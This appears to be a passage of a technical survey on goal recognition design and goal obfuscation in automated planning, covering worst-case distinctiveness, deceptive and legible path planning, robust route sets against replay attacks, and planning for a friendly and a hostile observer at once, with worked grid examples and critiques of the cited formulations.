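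### Worst-case distinctiveness

Keren, Gal and Karpas introduced *worst-case distinctiveness*, or wcd, in 2014 as part of goal recognition design. When the observer sees every action, it is the length of the longest prefix that legal plans to two different goals have in common:

wcd = max { |π| : π begins a legal plan to *g* and also a legal plan to some *g*′ ≠ *g* }

*A New Metric and Method for Goal Identification Control* retells their example of a room, such as an airport hall, with one entrance and two exits, one for domestic flights and one for international. The agent's goal becomes clear once it turns left or right.

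Suppose the hall is five squares wide and four deep. The entrance is in the middle of the near row, the domestic gate is in the far left corner and the international gate is in the far right. The agent moves one square at a time, so each gate is five steps away, three up and two sideways. If the legal plans are the shortest ones, every route to the domestic gate uses only upward and left steps, and every route to the international gate uses only upward and right steps. The two sets of routes can share only the three upward steps, so wcd = 3.

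This figure is for the least informative route, and an agent that isn't trying to hide its goal will usually reveal it sooner. Of the ten shortest routes to each gate, four turn at the first step, three at the second, two at the third and one at the fourth. An agent that picked one of the ten at random would keep its goal ambiguous for one step on average.

### Shortening the ambiguous prefix and lengthening it

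A designer who wants to recognise goals early tries to lower the wcd. In the hall, she could put a barrier on the square in front of the entrance. The agent then has to turn at its first step, so wcd = 0, and each gate is still five steps away. An agent that wants privacy looks for a route that attains the wcd. In the open hall, it would walk straight to the far wall before turning.

The designer's task is harder than the agent's because she must deal with every legal plan, while the agent needs only one good plan. Her result also depends on which plans she counts as legal. If the agent is willing to take two extra steps, the wcd in the open hall rises from 3 to 5, and the barrier no longer lowers it. The agent can go left, up, up, right and up, which brings it to the middle of the far wall after five steps, with each gate two steps away. A screen from the barrier to the far wall would reduce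 the wcd to 2, because the agent could then do no better than step to one side and back.

The longest ambiguous prefix isn't always best for the agent. The table compares three routes to the domestic gate in the open hall. Each entry gives the number of ambiguous steps, then the number of steps left after the last ambiguous one.

| Route | Total steps | Observer expects a shortest route | Observer allows two extra steps |
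|---|---|---|---|
| Left, left, up, up, up | 5 | 0, then 5 to go | 1, then 4 to go |
| Up, up, up, left, left | 5 | 3, then 2 to go | 4, then 1 to go |
| Up, up, up, down, up, left, left | 7 | Not a route she expects | 5, then 2 to go |

Against an observer who allows two extra steps, the seven-step route stays ambiguous longest, but the direct route in the second row gets closer to the gate before she can be sure of the goal. The convoy should prefer the direct route because it leaves the assassin less time. An agent that only has to hide its goal until a guard goes off duty should prefer the seven-step route. Masters and Sardina call the convoy's aim "deceiving further" and the other agent's aim "deceiving longer".

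Their own measure is how far the agent gets towards its goal while still deceiving the observer. Their observer considers a goal more probable the more the agent's shortest distance to it has fallen since the start. A step is deceptive unless the true goal is strictly more probable than every other goal, and the *last deceptive point* is the last such step on the path. They measure its position by path completion, the shortest distance from the start to the goal minus the shortest distance from that point to the goal, so pacing back and forth does not raise the score. In the hall, the two gates are equally probable anywhere in the middle column, and the closest deceptive square to the domestic gate is two steps away, so no route can score more than 5 − 2 = 3. On the direct route, this observer would already favour the domestic gate after the first step to the left, when the observer in the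 last column of the table still considers both gates possible.

### Partial and noisy sensors

The calculations so far assume that the observer sees every move. Keren, Gal and Karpas, in *Privacy Preserving Plans in Partially Observable Environments* (2016), extend the wcd to observers who don't. As in Kulkarni and colleagues' framework, several actions can share a token. But here one action may also produce any of several tokens, and a null token means that the observer doesn't even see that an action took place.

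A path is now non-distinctive if at least one of the token sequences it might produce also fits the beginning of a legal plan to another goal. The wcd is the length of the longest such path. If the sensor in the hall reports "sideways" without a direction, the routes up and to either side look the same from start to finish, and the wcd for shortest routes is 5.

The words "at least one" make this measure cautious for a designer but optimistic for an agent. Suppose the sensor does detect directions, but half the time it mistakes a sideways step for a step up. The agent's path may then produce "up" five times, a sequence that fits both gates, so the wcd is again 5. But this happens only a quarter of the time, because the sensor has to misread both sideways steps. Keren and colleagues deliberately ignore how likely each token is, and say only that the path they find "potentially" maximises privacy.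 An agent that needed a guarantee would have to consider the most revealing tokens its path might produce.

The measure also counts a prefix as ambiguous whenever more than one goal is left, which corresponds to *k* = 2. A convoy with five possible destinations could have a long ambiguous prefix during which the observer has narrowed the destinations down to two.

### Computing it with an ordinary planner

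The direct way to find the wcd is to search through all paths and solve a recognition problem for every token sequence each path might produce. With noisy sensors, the number of sequences can grow exponentially with the length of the path. Keren and colleagues instead turn the question into a classical planning problem, which they call *common-declare*. It takes two goals at a time and works like this:

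1. Two imaginary agents start from the same state, one for each goal. Each has its own copy of every fluent, so neither affects the other. Every real action costs 1.
2. When an agent acts, the planner chooses one of the tokens that the action could produce. The agent has to declare that token before it can act again.
3. If both agents are waiting to declare the same token, they can do so together, at a cost of ε/2. An agent can declare an unobserved action for free.
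4. Once either agent declares a visible token by itself, the goals count as exposed. Joint declarations are no longer possible, and the first agent pays ε for each token. The second agent pays nothing.

ε is so small that all the declarations together cost less than one real action, so neither agent takes a detour to get the discount. Each chooses among its shortest plans so that the joint declarations last as long as possible. In the hall with full visibility, walking up three times before turning costs 10 + 3.5ε, while turning at once costs 10 + 5ε. The planner therefore picks the first, which gives this pair of goals a value of three, the number of steps before the exposure. The wcd of the whole problem is the largest such value over all ordered pairs of goals.

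As printed, these costs can favour the wrong plan when some actions are unobserved. An unobserved action costs ε less than a separate declaration, while a joint declaration costs only ε/2 less. A plan with two unobserved steps before exposure therefore has a lower cost than one with three jointly declared steps, although the second stays ambiguous for longer. Adding ε/2 to the first agent's cost for each unobserved action before exposure would correct this.

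An agent that wants privacy can use the same program. It knows its own goal, so with five candidate goals it has to solve four planning problems instead of twenty. It then follows the first agent's part of whichever solution has the longest ambiguous prefix. If several prefixes tie and only the shortest plans are legal, it doesn't matter which one the planner returns, because all the plans have the same length and so the same number of steps left after the prefix.

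This construction resembles the translation suggested earlier for k-ambiguous plans, but it uses only two copies of the domain, which must match for as long as possible instead of until the end.

### What changes with the sensor

Keren and colleagues tested the method on 20 Logistics problems, 12 Blocksworld problems and 34 navigation problems on a 25 × 25 grid, with several sensor models for each. The invisible actions were loading and unloading in Logistics, picking up and putting down in Blocksworld, and a random tenth of the moves on the grid. The coarser sensors kept those actions invisible and made the others harder to tell apart. The table shows the average wcd.

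| What the observer sees | Logistics | Blocksworld | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 1 | 5.3 | 2.8 |
| Every action except the invisible ones | 1.2 | 6.1 | 3.02 |
| Only which object the action affects | 1.2 | 6.1 | – |
| Only the type of action | 13 | 8.5 | – |
| Only which block of four squares the agent enters | – | – | 3.09 |
| A noisy token | 13 | 8.5 | 3.18 |

How long the agent can keep its goal ambiguous seems to depend more on which details the observer misses than on how much she misses. In Logistics, an observer who knows only which truck, plane or package an action affects does as well as one who sees the whole action. If she knows only that some truck drove or some plane flew, the agent can stay ambiguous about eleven times as long as it could if she saw everything. The experiments of Kulkarni and colleagues used sensors that report only the type of action, which made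 the goal much easier to hide.

The noisy sensor in Logistics and Blocksworld reports either the object or the type. Its wcd equals that of the type-only sensor, as expected, because wcd measures the worst case, in which the noisy sensor always reports the type. An agent under the noisy sensor would usually hide its goal less well than in this worst case.

The method was usable but slow on the harder settings. With a limit of 30 minutes, it solved 70% of the Logistics problems and 75% of the Blocksworld problems under noisy sensors, and those it solved took over six minutes on average. With every action visible, it averaged 264 seconds in Logistics, while the 2014 compilation, which can't handle partial visibility, averaged 2.85 seconds. The share of problems solved differed between sensors, so the averages for different sensors may not cover the same problems.

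An agent can sometimes change the sensor as well as the route. Keren and colleagues give the example of someone who turns off their phone's GPS, so that an observer can locate them only by mobile phone cell. They prove that a finer sensor can never raise the wcd. An agent can compute the wcd with and without GPS to see how much privacy it would gain by turning GPS off, then decide whether the gain is worth a less accurate map. The same theorem means that a designer can add sensors without making recognition harder in the worst case.

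### Showing the goal early

Someone who has to react to a friendly agent also benefits from early information. The legibility score of Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), from their work on robot motion, gives most weight to the beginning of a path. If a path takes time *T* and P(*G* | *t*) is the probability that the observer gives the true goal after seeing the path up to time *t*, then

legibility = ∫ *f*(*t*) P(*G* | *t*) d*t* / ∫ *f*(*t*) d*t*, with *f*(*t*) = *T* − *t*

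In the hall, we can replace the integrals with sums over the five steps, weighted 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. Suppose the observer expects a shortest route and considers both gates equally likely until the agent turns. A route that turns at the first step scores 1. The route that goes straight up first scores (4 + 3 + 2) × 0.5 + 1 = 5.5 out of 10, or 0.55. An offline observer would call both routes 1-legible. The last step has zero weight, so the finished trace doesn't affect this score, whereas the offline definition depends only on the finished trace.

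In *Action Selection for Transparent Planning*, MacNally, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2018) go further and let the agent put its goal aside until it has made that goal clear. In one example, a robot has lettered blocks and the observer knows that it will spell either BASH or HABS. The efficient first move is the same for both words, so the observer would learn nothing from it. The robot, whose goal is BASH, picks up the S instead and assembles ASH on top of the B. If the observer still isn't convinced, the robot can take the A off and put it back.

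The planner uses a model of how the observer recognises goals. MacNally and colleagues call this model a stereotype. At each step, the planner searches for actions that bring the observer's predicted belief close to certainty about the true goal. It scores a plan by the average distance from certainty over all the steps, which favours plans that make the goal clear early. It stops when the true goal's probability exceeds that of every rival by at least 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of candidate goals. With two goals, this means at least 75% to 25%. With five, it can mean only 36% for the true goal and 16% for each of the others.

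MacNally and colleagues compared their transparent planner with LAMA, an ordinary planner that just pursues the goal, in nine domains with simulated observers. Two of the observer stereotypes judge goals by the cost of the plans that would fit the observed actions. With these observers, the transparent planner needed 37% to 85% as many steps as LAMA to reach the threshold, depending on the domain. A third stereotype counts landmarks (unavoidable actions). With this observer, the planners were about equal in five domains, but the transparent planner needed 1.3 to 1.9 times as many steps in the other four. MacNally and colleagues attribute this to the looping behaviour, which delays the landmarks this observer counts. The planner predicted beliefs with a cost-based model throughout, so an agent that tries to be clear may become less clear if its model of the observer is wrong.

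### Why hiding needs a budget

An agent that plans transparently can convince the observer first and then head for its goal with an ordinary planner. Hiding a goal is harder to separate from pursuing it. MacNally and colleagues say that obfuscation seems to require only a different target belief, but they find it hard to think of a setting with an entirely passive observer where this would be meaningful. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) identifies a more basic problem, which is that an agent rewarded only for hiding its goal may do nothing. In the hall, it could stand at the entrance forever, and neither gate would become more likely than the other.

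The agent therefore needs a task and a limit on how long it can take. In *Resource Bounded Goal Obfuscation in Adversarial Environments*, Kulkarni, Klenk and colleagues (2018) require the agent to reach its true goal within a budget while keeping a subset of the candidate goals equally likely for as long as possible. This is more demanding than the wcd, which requires only that a second goal remain possible.

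The hall shows why the agent may have to settle for a subset of the goals. If there is also a café in the near left corner, two steps from the entrance, and the observer judges goals by how much nearer the agent has come to each, as in Masters and Sardina's model, no first step keeps all three goals level. A step up favours the two gates over the café, and a step to the left favours the café and the domestic gate over the international one. An agent bound for the domestic gate can keep it level with the international gate for three steps or with the café for two. With seven steps instead of five, the agent can keep the two gates level for five steps by pacing up and down the middle column, though the two extra steps bring it no closer to its own gate before it has to turn.

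The plan also has to be secure against replay attacks, which can conflict with choosing the longest ambiguity for each goal separately. In the hall, an agent bound for either gate would go straight up, and only an agent bound for the café would start with a step to the left. An observer who can rerun the algorithm would therefore recognise the café agent at once, although the domestic gate looks equally likely from the agent's new position. Choosing a plan that attains the wcd for each goal has the same weakness. According to Bernardini (2020), this is optimal if the observer watches only once, but an observer who watches repeated runs may learn the strategy, and the chosen paths may then reveal the goal much earlier.

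## Sets of routes that protect every destination

An agent can avoid this weakness by planning its routes to all destinations together, assuming that the observer will learn them all. Bernardini, Fagnani and Franco (2020), in *An Optimization Approach to Robust Goal Obfuscation*, start from a *strategy*, a set of routes with at least one to each destination. For each trip, the agent picks a destination and randomly chooses one of the set's routes to it. An observer who mounts a replay attack learns only this set of routes, which the agent already assumed she would know.

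The agent moves over a map of junctions and roads. At some junctions the observer sees the agent, and at the others she sees nothing. Bernardini and colleagues consider this harder for the agent than the many-to-one tokens of Kulkarni and colleagues, because each sighting reveals the agent's exact position. The observer knows the map, the destinations and which junctions she can see. We first assume she can see every junction.

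### How close the agent gets

The observer can identify the destination once every route in the set that fits what she has seen leads to the same place. The *disclosing distance* of a route is how far the agent still has to go at that moment. For a whole set P, Bernardini and colleagues take the largest value:

λ(P) = max over routes γ in P of the distance left on γ when the observer can first identify its destination

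Suppose P has one route to each gate in the airport hall, and both routes go straight up to the far wall before turning. The first sideways step reveals the gate with one step left, so λ(P) = 1. If the domestic route turned left at the entrance instead, the first step on either route would reveal the gate with four steps left, so λ(P) would be 4.

Keeping routes together may make them longer, so a set also has a cost:

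C(P) = max over routes γ in P of (length of γ) / (shortest distance to its destination)

A cost of 1.5 means that no trip is more than 50% longer than it has to be. This gives the agent two optimisation problems:

- find the cheapest set whose disclosing distance is at most λ;
- find the set with the smallest disclosing distance whose cost is at most C.

A convoy that is safe within 500 metres of its destination has the first problem, and a convoy with limited fuel has the second.

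### Routes that cover each other

One route *covers* another at distance λ if they lead to different destinations and stay together long enough that the covered route has at most λ left after the first separate step. A set achieves a disclosing distance of λ exactly when every route in it is covered at distance λ by another route in the set.

One route can cover another without being covered by it. Suppose a corridor leads left from the near left corner of the hall to a lounge four squares along. The lounge is six steps from the entrance and seven from the domestic gate. To protect an agent bound for the lounge, some route to a gate has to go most of the way to the lounge and then turn back. That gate route covers the lounge route, but the lounge route doesn't cover the gate route, because the gate is still far away where the two routes separate. The gate route needs protection after the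 turn. A route to the other gate can provide it by following the first gate route, including the detour, as far as the middle of the far wall.

Bernardini and colleagues prove that an agent never needs a set more complicated than one in which each route either belongs to a pair that cover each other or has a cover that belongs to such a pair. In outline, suppose B covers A but A doesn't cover B. When they part, B still has more than λ to go, so it needs a cover C that stays with it beyond that point. C therefore also shares A's route up to where A turns off. If B doesn't cover C, then C needs a cover that stays with it for even longer, and so on. Because the set is finite, the chain must end in two routes that cover each other. Both share A's route as far as A's turn-off, and at least one of them leads somewhere other than A's destination, so it covers A directly. The agent can then drop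 all the routes in between.

The agent can therefore protect destinations that are close together by using a shared route that splits late. For an isolated destination, the agent needs three routes that approach it together. One ends there, and the other two continue to a pair of destinations that are close to each other.

### A limit that no budget can beat

Every strategy needs at least one pair of routes that cover each other. The two routes must split at a point from which the agent can get within λ of either destination in one more step. If no pair of destinations has such a point, no set of routes can achieve λ, however long the routes are.

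Bernardini and colleagues write λ* for the smallest λ at which such a point exists. On an open grid, λ* is half the distance between the two closest destinations, rounded up, minus one. The gates are four steps apart, so λ* = 1. Bernardini and colleagues prove that an agent with a large enough budget can always attain λ*. Two destinations that are close together can therefore protect all the others, as long as the roads allow the detours.

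### Finding the cheapest set

For a given λ, the algorithm works as follows:

1. If a destination is within λ of the origin, use a shortest route to it. The agent can't be farther away than λ when the observer identifies it.
2. For every other destination, look for partners close enough to share a late split. Try each partner and each possible splitting point, join up the shortest paths between them, and keep the cheapest pair of routes.
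3. Try the three-route pattern too, with every pair of close neighbours, every turn-off near the destination and every point where the pair could split. Keep it if it is cheaper than the best pair of routes.
4. Combine the routes chosen for all the destinations.

The resulting set has at most three routes per destination, and Bernardini and colleagues prove that no other set achieves the same λ at a lower cost. The three-route pattern can have a lower cost even for a destination with a close neighbour, because obstacles may raise the cost of reaching their shared splitting point.

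They solve the first problem for λ*, then for increasing values of λ, and record the cost each time. The agent can then look up the smallest λ its budget allows. The table lists these costs for the hall with the lounge.

| Disclosing distance | How the agent protects the lounge | Longest route to a gate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | It can't | – | – |
| 1 | Some gate routes first go to within 2 steps of the lounge | 13 steps | 2.6 |
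| 2 | Some gate routes first go to within 3 steps of the lounge | 11 steps | 2.2 |
| 3 | A shortest route to the domestic gate starts along the near row | 5 steps | 1 |

The extra distance drops suddenly at λ = 3 because the near left corner becomes an acceptable place for the lounge and domestic routes to split, and it lies on a shortest route to each destination. At smaller values of λ, only agents bound for the gates walk farther than necessary, since an agent bound for the lounge always walks the minimum of six steps.

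### Joint planning compared with separate planning

As the café example showed, an agent that maximises worst-case distinctiveness separately for each goal can reveal its goal at the first step once the observer knows its routes. Bernardini and colleagues compare this approach with joint planning on a 10 × 10 grid with four destinations, using the same cost limit for both. Once the observer has learned the separately chosen routes, the distinctiveness for one destination is 0, so the agent's first move reveals that destination. With the jointly planned routes, distinctiveness stays at 4 however much the observer learns.

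### Experiments on grids and city maps

Bernardini and colleagues tested the algorithm on square grids of up to 200 × 200 junctions and on 256 × 256 maps of parts of Shanghai, Boston, New York and Denver. They placed four to 12 destinations at random and averaged the run times over 100 problems for each setting. With every junction visible and 12 destinations, the algorithm took an average of under four minutes on the largest grids and around six minutes on Denver, the slowest of the four cities.

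Run time rises with λ because there are more possible splitting points to try. At the largest values tested, it reached about 400 seconds for a 100 × 100 grid with eight destinations and about 30 minutes for Shanghai with 12.

The travel required fell sharply at certain values of λ on these maps too, when splitting points that took less travel to reach became available. An agent that can accept a slightly larger disclosing distance may therefore save a lot of travel. The agent also travelled less when the observer could see fewer junctions. The experiments measured only travel and run time, so they don't show how often an observer would guess the destination correctly.

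### Junctions the observer can't see

The algorithm assumes that every junction is visible, so Bernardini and colleagues first convert a partly hidden map into a fully visible one. They keep only the visible junctions and connect two of them whenever the agent can travel from one to the other without being seen. Each new road is as long as the shortest hidden path between its two junctions. After solving the problem on the new map, they replace each new road with that hidden path. They state a theorem that the two maps have the same minimum cost and the same minimum disclosing distance.

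The theorem seems to require an observer who can't time the agent. In one of Bernardini and colleagues' examples, an agent heading for the fourth destination passes through two hidden junctions, A and B, and then becomes visible at C, one step from the end. They give the route's disclosing distance as 1. But on any other route that was still possible, the agent would have appeared at the visible junction F by the second step. An observer who knows when the agent left and how fast it moves can identify the destination when nothing appears at F, with two steps to go. Their formal definition includes this timing information because it compares routes step by step, but the worked example and the conversion leave it out.

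### Sets of routes that reveal the destination

A friendly agent can also plan routes jointly to make its destination easier to recognize. In *Optimizing pathfinding for goal legibility and recognition in cooperative partially observable environments*, Bernardini, Fagnani and colleagues (2024) consider a supervisor who monitors many warehouse robots and may start watching one halfway through its trip. The planner gives the robots one route to each destination, with as little overlap as the budget allows. It gives the supervisor a table that matches short sequences of sightings to destinations.

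They measure success by the *legibility delay*, the number of moves the supervisor has to watch before she can be sure of the destination, wherever on the route she starts watching. Worst-case distinctiveness counts only the moves that routes share at the start. If two routes differ from the first move but overlap for three moves in the middle, their worst-case distinctiveness is 0 and their legibility delay is 4. In the hall with one lounge, the routes to the three destinations can leave the entrance in different directions and never overlap, so the supervisor needs to watch only one move.

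When the aim is to hide the destination, a route is protected if one other route covers it, so the problem can be split into pairs and triples of routes. A legible route has to differ from every other route. The roads chosen for one route therefore limit the choices for the others, and the planner has to consider them all at once. Bernardini and colleagues do this by turning the task into a minimum-cost flow problem, a standard problem about sending goods through a network with limited capacity.

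### What the observer can infer from the odds

The disclosing distance guarantees only that a second destination remains possible. It doesn't measure how likely that destination is. Bernardini and colleagues mention that some applications might require more than two destinations to remain possible, but this would not make them equally likely.

The following calculation is original. Suppose the hall has a second lounge at the end of a matching corridor on the right, and the four destinations are equally likely. The lowest-cost set for λ = 1 has eight routes, one to each lounge and three to each gate. Of the three routes to each gate, one goes straight up, one goes via the left corridor and one goes via the right corridor. An agent bound for a gate picks one of that gate's three routes at random.

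Now the observer sees the agent step left from the entrance. An agent bound for the left lounge always does this, while an agent bound for either gate does it a third of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the agent is going to the left lounge is

1 / (1 + 1/3 + 1/3) = 60%

The guarantee holds, because the observer can't be certain until the agent is one step from the lounge. But with five steps to go, when three destinations are still possible, she already thinks the lounge is more likely than not. If she names the most likely destination after the agent's first step, she is right 58% of the time, compared with 25% before the agent moves.

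The problem gets worse as the number of isolated destinations grows, because the same pair of neighbours has to cover them all. With *m* isolated destinations, each with its own approach, an agent bound for one of the pair chooses among *m* + 1 routes and uses each less often. The 60% becomes (*m* + 1)/(*m* + 3), which is 85% for 12 destinations, ten of them isolated.

The agent could improve its odds by choosing some routes more often than others. If an agent bound for a gate always took a detour, left or right with equal probability, the 60% would fall to 50%. Its average trip would grow from 10.3 steps to 13, compared with five for the shortest route. With these eight routes, no choice of probabilities can bring the observer's overall chance below 50%, because half of all trips go to a lounge and she can always name the lounge on the side the agent turns towards. Getting below 50% would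 require an agent bound for one lounge to sometimes set off towards the other.

*On the Transit Obfuscation Problem* (2024) covers a related task in which the start and end of a trip are public and the agent has to look at a secret target on the way. It describes an algorithm that divides the map into parts and plans routes that keep the target anonymous, even from an adversary who has the agent's code and sees its whole path.

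### How secrecy improves with time

In *Delay-Predictability Trade-offs in Reaching a Secret Goal*, Tsitsiklis and Xu (2018) study how much secrecy an agent can gain by travelling for longer. In their *goal prediction game*, an agent moves along the edges of a graph towards a secret goal, which may be any of the *n* locations. An adversary sees every move and knows the agent's strategy, but doesn't know the goal or the agent's random choices. She can make one guess, at any time up to and including the moment of arrival, and wins if it is right. Tsitsiklis and Xu compare her to police who can raid only one location, because a failed raid would reveal that they were watching.

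Suppose all locations are equally likely. Let *w* be the average number of steps the agent is willing to take, and *d* the graph's diameter, which is the longest of the shortest distances between two locations. If the agent plays as well as possible, the adversary's best chance of winning, *Q*(*w*), satisfies

1/(2*w* + 1) ≤ *Q*(*w*) ≤ 2/(*w* − *d*)

So her chance is roughly inversely proportional to the time the agent spends, whatever the shape of the graph. On a 10 × 10 grid, where *d* = 18, an agent that takes 58 steps on average can limit her chance to between 0.9% and 5%. With 98 steps, the range is 0.5% to 2.5%.

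To achieve the upper bound, the agent does the following:

1. It plans a loop that visits every location, by walking round a tree that connects them all. The loop crosses each of the tree's *n* − 1 edges twice, so it has 2(*n* − 1) steps.
2. It divides the loop into overlapping segments of length *r* = *w* − *d*, one for each starting point.
3. It picks at random one of the segments that contain its goal, goes to the start of that segment and follows it until it reaches the goal.

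Every location is in at least *r* segments, so an agent with a given goal picks any particular segment with probability at most 1/*r*. Adding up the adversary's chances of guessing the goal correctly over all 2(*n* − 1) segments gives a total of less than 2/*r*. This holds even if the agent announces its segment in advance, because it would have announced the same segment for many other goals.

For the lower bound, the adversary barely needs to study the route. Since the agent arrives after at most *w* steps on average, at least one arrival time has a probability of 1/(2*w* + 1) or more. She waits for that time and names the agent's current location as the goal. In simulations on random graphs with 100 locations, Tsitsiklis and Xu found that the success of this strategy fell almost exactly in inverse proportion to the agent's travel time.

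The agent gains so much in this game because any location it passes might be its goal, and the adversary must commit before she sees where the agent stops. By contrast, in the model of Bernardini and colleagues, the agent can't pass through one destination on its way to another, and there are usually few destinations.

Tsitsiklis and Xu's bound is also much weaker when only a few locations are plausible goals. If *c* is the probability of the most likely goal, the upper bound becomes 2*nc*/(*w* − *d*), and the lower bound is at least *c*. The hall with two lounges has 28 squares and a diameter of 12, and each of its four destinations has a probability of 1/4. Even with 28 steps, the most the theorem covers, the bounds put the adversary's chance between 25% and 88%. Tsitsiklis and Xu acknowledge the gap for uneven probabilities and leave it open.

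Their agent also moves exactly as it intends. *Anonymous Stochastic Routing* (2019) extends the game to agents whose moves may go wrong, with an adversary who guesses after the trip is over. Under these conditions, an agent that sticks to a planned path may spend much of its time getting from one planned point to the next, which multiplies the time it needs for the same level of secrecy.

### When an early guess is worth more

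The adversary in the goal prediction game gains nothing by guessing early, but a defender who has to move troops or guards benefits from an early guess. *Speed vs Accuracy in Goal Recognition for Time-Sensitive Applications* (Bernardini, Fagnani and Franco, 2025) accounts for both the chance of guessing correctly and the attacker's distance from the target. An attacker heads for one of several targets, and at some point the defender has to commit her resources to one of them. She fails if she picks the wrong target. If she picks the right one when the attacker is a distance *x* away, she saves it with probability *q*(*x*), which increases with *x*.

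The worked example has two equally likely targets, each with two routes. The short routes have length 3 and reveal the target with a distance of 2 left. The ambiguous routes have length 4 and share their first half, so they reveal the target only with a distance of 1 left. An attacker that wanted the smallest disclosing distance would always choose the ambiguous routes. But if *q*(*x*) = *x*/4, the defender could then succeed 50% of the time by picking a target at random before the attacker moved. If the attacker always used the short routes, the defender could also succeed 50% of the time by waiting for the first move.

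In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy, the attacker uses the short routes two-thirds of the time and the ambiguous ones a third of the time. The defender then has a 42% chance of success. In two-thirds of cases she commits herself before the attacker moves, because she loses time by waiting for information.

The best mixture depends on how much warning the defender needs. If a distance of 3 is enough to guarantee her success, the short routes lose their advantage, and the attacker uses the ambiguous ones at least half the time. The defender then always picks a target before the attacker moves, and her chance of success is 50%.

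## One plan for a friendly and a hostile observer

An agent often has a friendly observer and a hostile one at the same time. A footballer may want to fool a defender and signal to a teammate with one movement, and a convoy's escort may need to know a destination that an ambusher must not learn. *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* calls this the *mixed-observer controlled observability planning problem*. The agent carries out a single plan, which should let the ally narrow down the candidate goals while preventing the adversary from doing so.

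### Two observers and two beliefs

Each observer has its own observation function and initial belief, and the agent knows all of these. The rest of the setup is the same as with one observer.

The agent can inform one observer and not the other only if they see or know different things. If both start with the same belief and always receive the same tokens, their beliefs stay identical, so the adversary can rule out every goal that the ally can. Different initial beliefs can be enough, even when the sensors are the same. Kulkarni and colleagues allow for such beliefs in their definition, although they write that there is nothing to balance when the two observers have the same sensors. Suppose one crate is waiting outside the port, both observers see only "acquire" and "load", and only the ally has heard that the crate is red. After those two tokens, the ally knows that the red crate is aboard,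 while the adversary still considers all three colours possible.

An agent can also create the difference itself, for example by agreeing with its ally beforehand on what certain actions will mean.

### Goal difference

In the paper's main example, a truck collects two packages. Factory A has two packages and factory B has two, so there are six possible pairs, each a candidate goal. Both observers know the inventory. The adversary can't tell the packages apart at all. The ally can use a barcode database to identify the factory a package came from, but not the individual package.

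Kulkarni and colleagues score a plan by its *goal difference*. With *N*_X for the number of goals in the adversary's final belief and *N*_C for the number in the ally's,

GD = (*N*_X − *N*_C) / (*n* − 1)

The best result leaves the adversary with all *n* possible goals and the ally with one, so dividing by *n* − 1 makes the highest possible score 1.

| Packages the truck loads | Pairs left for the adversary | Pairs left for the ally | Goal difference |
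|---|---|---|---|
| Both from factory A | 6 | 1 | (6 − 1)/5 = 1 |
| One from each factory | 6 | 4 | (6 − 4)/5 = 0.4 |

Kulkarni and colleagues present these as two plans for the same truck, but the plans deliver different packages and so achieve different goals. A truck that needs one package from each factory can't raise its score by taking two from factory A. Four of the six possible pairs have one package from each factory, so if all six are equally likely, the truck's average score is 0.6.

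At the port, the agent does have a choice. Suppose the ally can see the colour of each crate that goes aboard, while the adversary sees only "acquire" and "load". An agent that wants red aboard can load first, which reveals the colour to both observers and scores 0. Or it can acquire first, which leaves three possible colours for the adversary and one for the ally, and scores (3 − 1)/2 = 1.

Goal difference gives equal weight to adding one candidate goal for the adversary and removing one for the ally. With six candidate goals, a plan that leaves the adversary with six and the ally with three scores 0.6. A plan that leaves them with three and one scores only 0.4, even though only this plan lets the ally identify the goal. An escort that has to drive to the right destination would prefer the second plan. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* mentions the alternative of computing all the Pareto-optimal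 plans, meaning those for which no other plan is better for one observer without being worse for the other. Someone who knows what the ally needs can then choose among them.

### An integer program for the best score

Kulkarni and colleagues offer two ways of finding a plan. The first is an integer program, which describes the problem as a set of whole-number variables, constraints on those variables and a quantity to maximise. A general-purpose solver then does the rest. Here every variable is 0 or 1, and the user fixes the number of steps in advance. The variables record:

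- the action the agent takes at each step and the state it reaches;
- the token each observer receives;
- the states in each observer's belief after each step;
- the actions each observer has to consider from those states, given the token;
- the candidate goals in each observer's final belief.

The solver maximises *N*_X − *N*_C. One group of constraints sets the agent's initial state and both observers' initial beliefs, and requires the last state to satisfy the true goal. Another makes the agent's states follow from its actions and allows at most one action per step. A third gives each observer the right token for each action and resulting state. The largest group encodes the belief update, so that a state is in an observer's belief exactly when some action consistent with the token leads to it from a state in the previous belief. A final constraint connects the last belief to the goals.

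That final constraint appears to be incomplete. It forces a goal's variable to be 1 whenever a state in the final belief satisfies the goal, but it doesn't force the variable to be 0 when no state does. This is harmless for the ally, because the solver already minimizes the number of ally variables set to 1. But it maximizes that number for the adversary, so it can count all *n* goals even if most of them are absent from the adversary's belief. As printed, the program therefore finds the plan that is clearest to the ally, regardless of what the adversary believes. The three-page conference version of *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* (2020) prints the same constraint. Adding a constraint that the adversary's variable for a goal can't exceed the number of states in the final belief that satisfy it would fix the problem. Kulkarni and colleagues may have included this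 in the program they ran.

With that repair, the solver finds the highest goal difference that any plan of the given length can achieve, though a longer plan might do better. The program also needs separate variables for every state at every step, which is manageable for a robot on a small grid but not for a fleet of trucks and aeroplanes.

### A search with two thresholds

The second method adapts Algorithm 1, the search for k-ambiguous and j-legible plans. Each node now holds the agent's state and both observers' beliefs. A plan passes the goal test if it reaches the true goal, leaves the adversary with at least *k* goals and leaves the ally with at most *j*. The heuristic combines the terms from the two single-observer versions, each applied to the relevant belief:

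*h* = *h*_true(*s*) + *h*_keep(*b*_X) − *h*_exclude(*b*_C)

The search stops at the first plan that passes, so it doesn't maximise the goal difference. It guarantees only a difference of at least (*k* − *j*)/(*n* − 1), which is 0 when *k* and *j* are equal.

Kulkarni and colleagues also state that, if all goals are equally likely, a perfectly rational adversary can infer the true goal with probability at most 1/*k*, and a perfectly rational ally can infer it with probability at least 1/*j*.

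The ally's guarantee holds even if some goals were more likely than others to begin with. The ally has at most *j* goals left, with probabilities that add up to 1, so the most likely goal has a probability of at least 1/*j*, and an ally who names it will be right at least that often. The adversary's guarantee, like the 1/*k* bound for a single observer, fails when some goals are more likely than others.

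The guarantee against the adversary also fails under a replay attack, because the search always starts from the true goal. The truck example happens to be safe because the adversary sees two identical loadings for every pair of packages.

The single-observer defence would need changes to work here, because the agent chooses its tokens without regard to its real goal, and the ally's tokens would be useless unless they depended on that goal. The agent could choose only the adversary's tokens this way, then search all the plans that produce those tokens and reach its real goal for one that is clear to the ally. Kulkarni and colleagues don't propose this, and some choices of tokens may have no suitable plan.

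### Results on six domains

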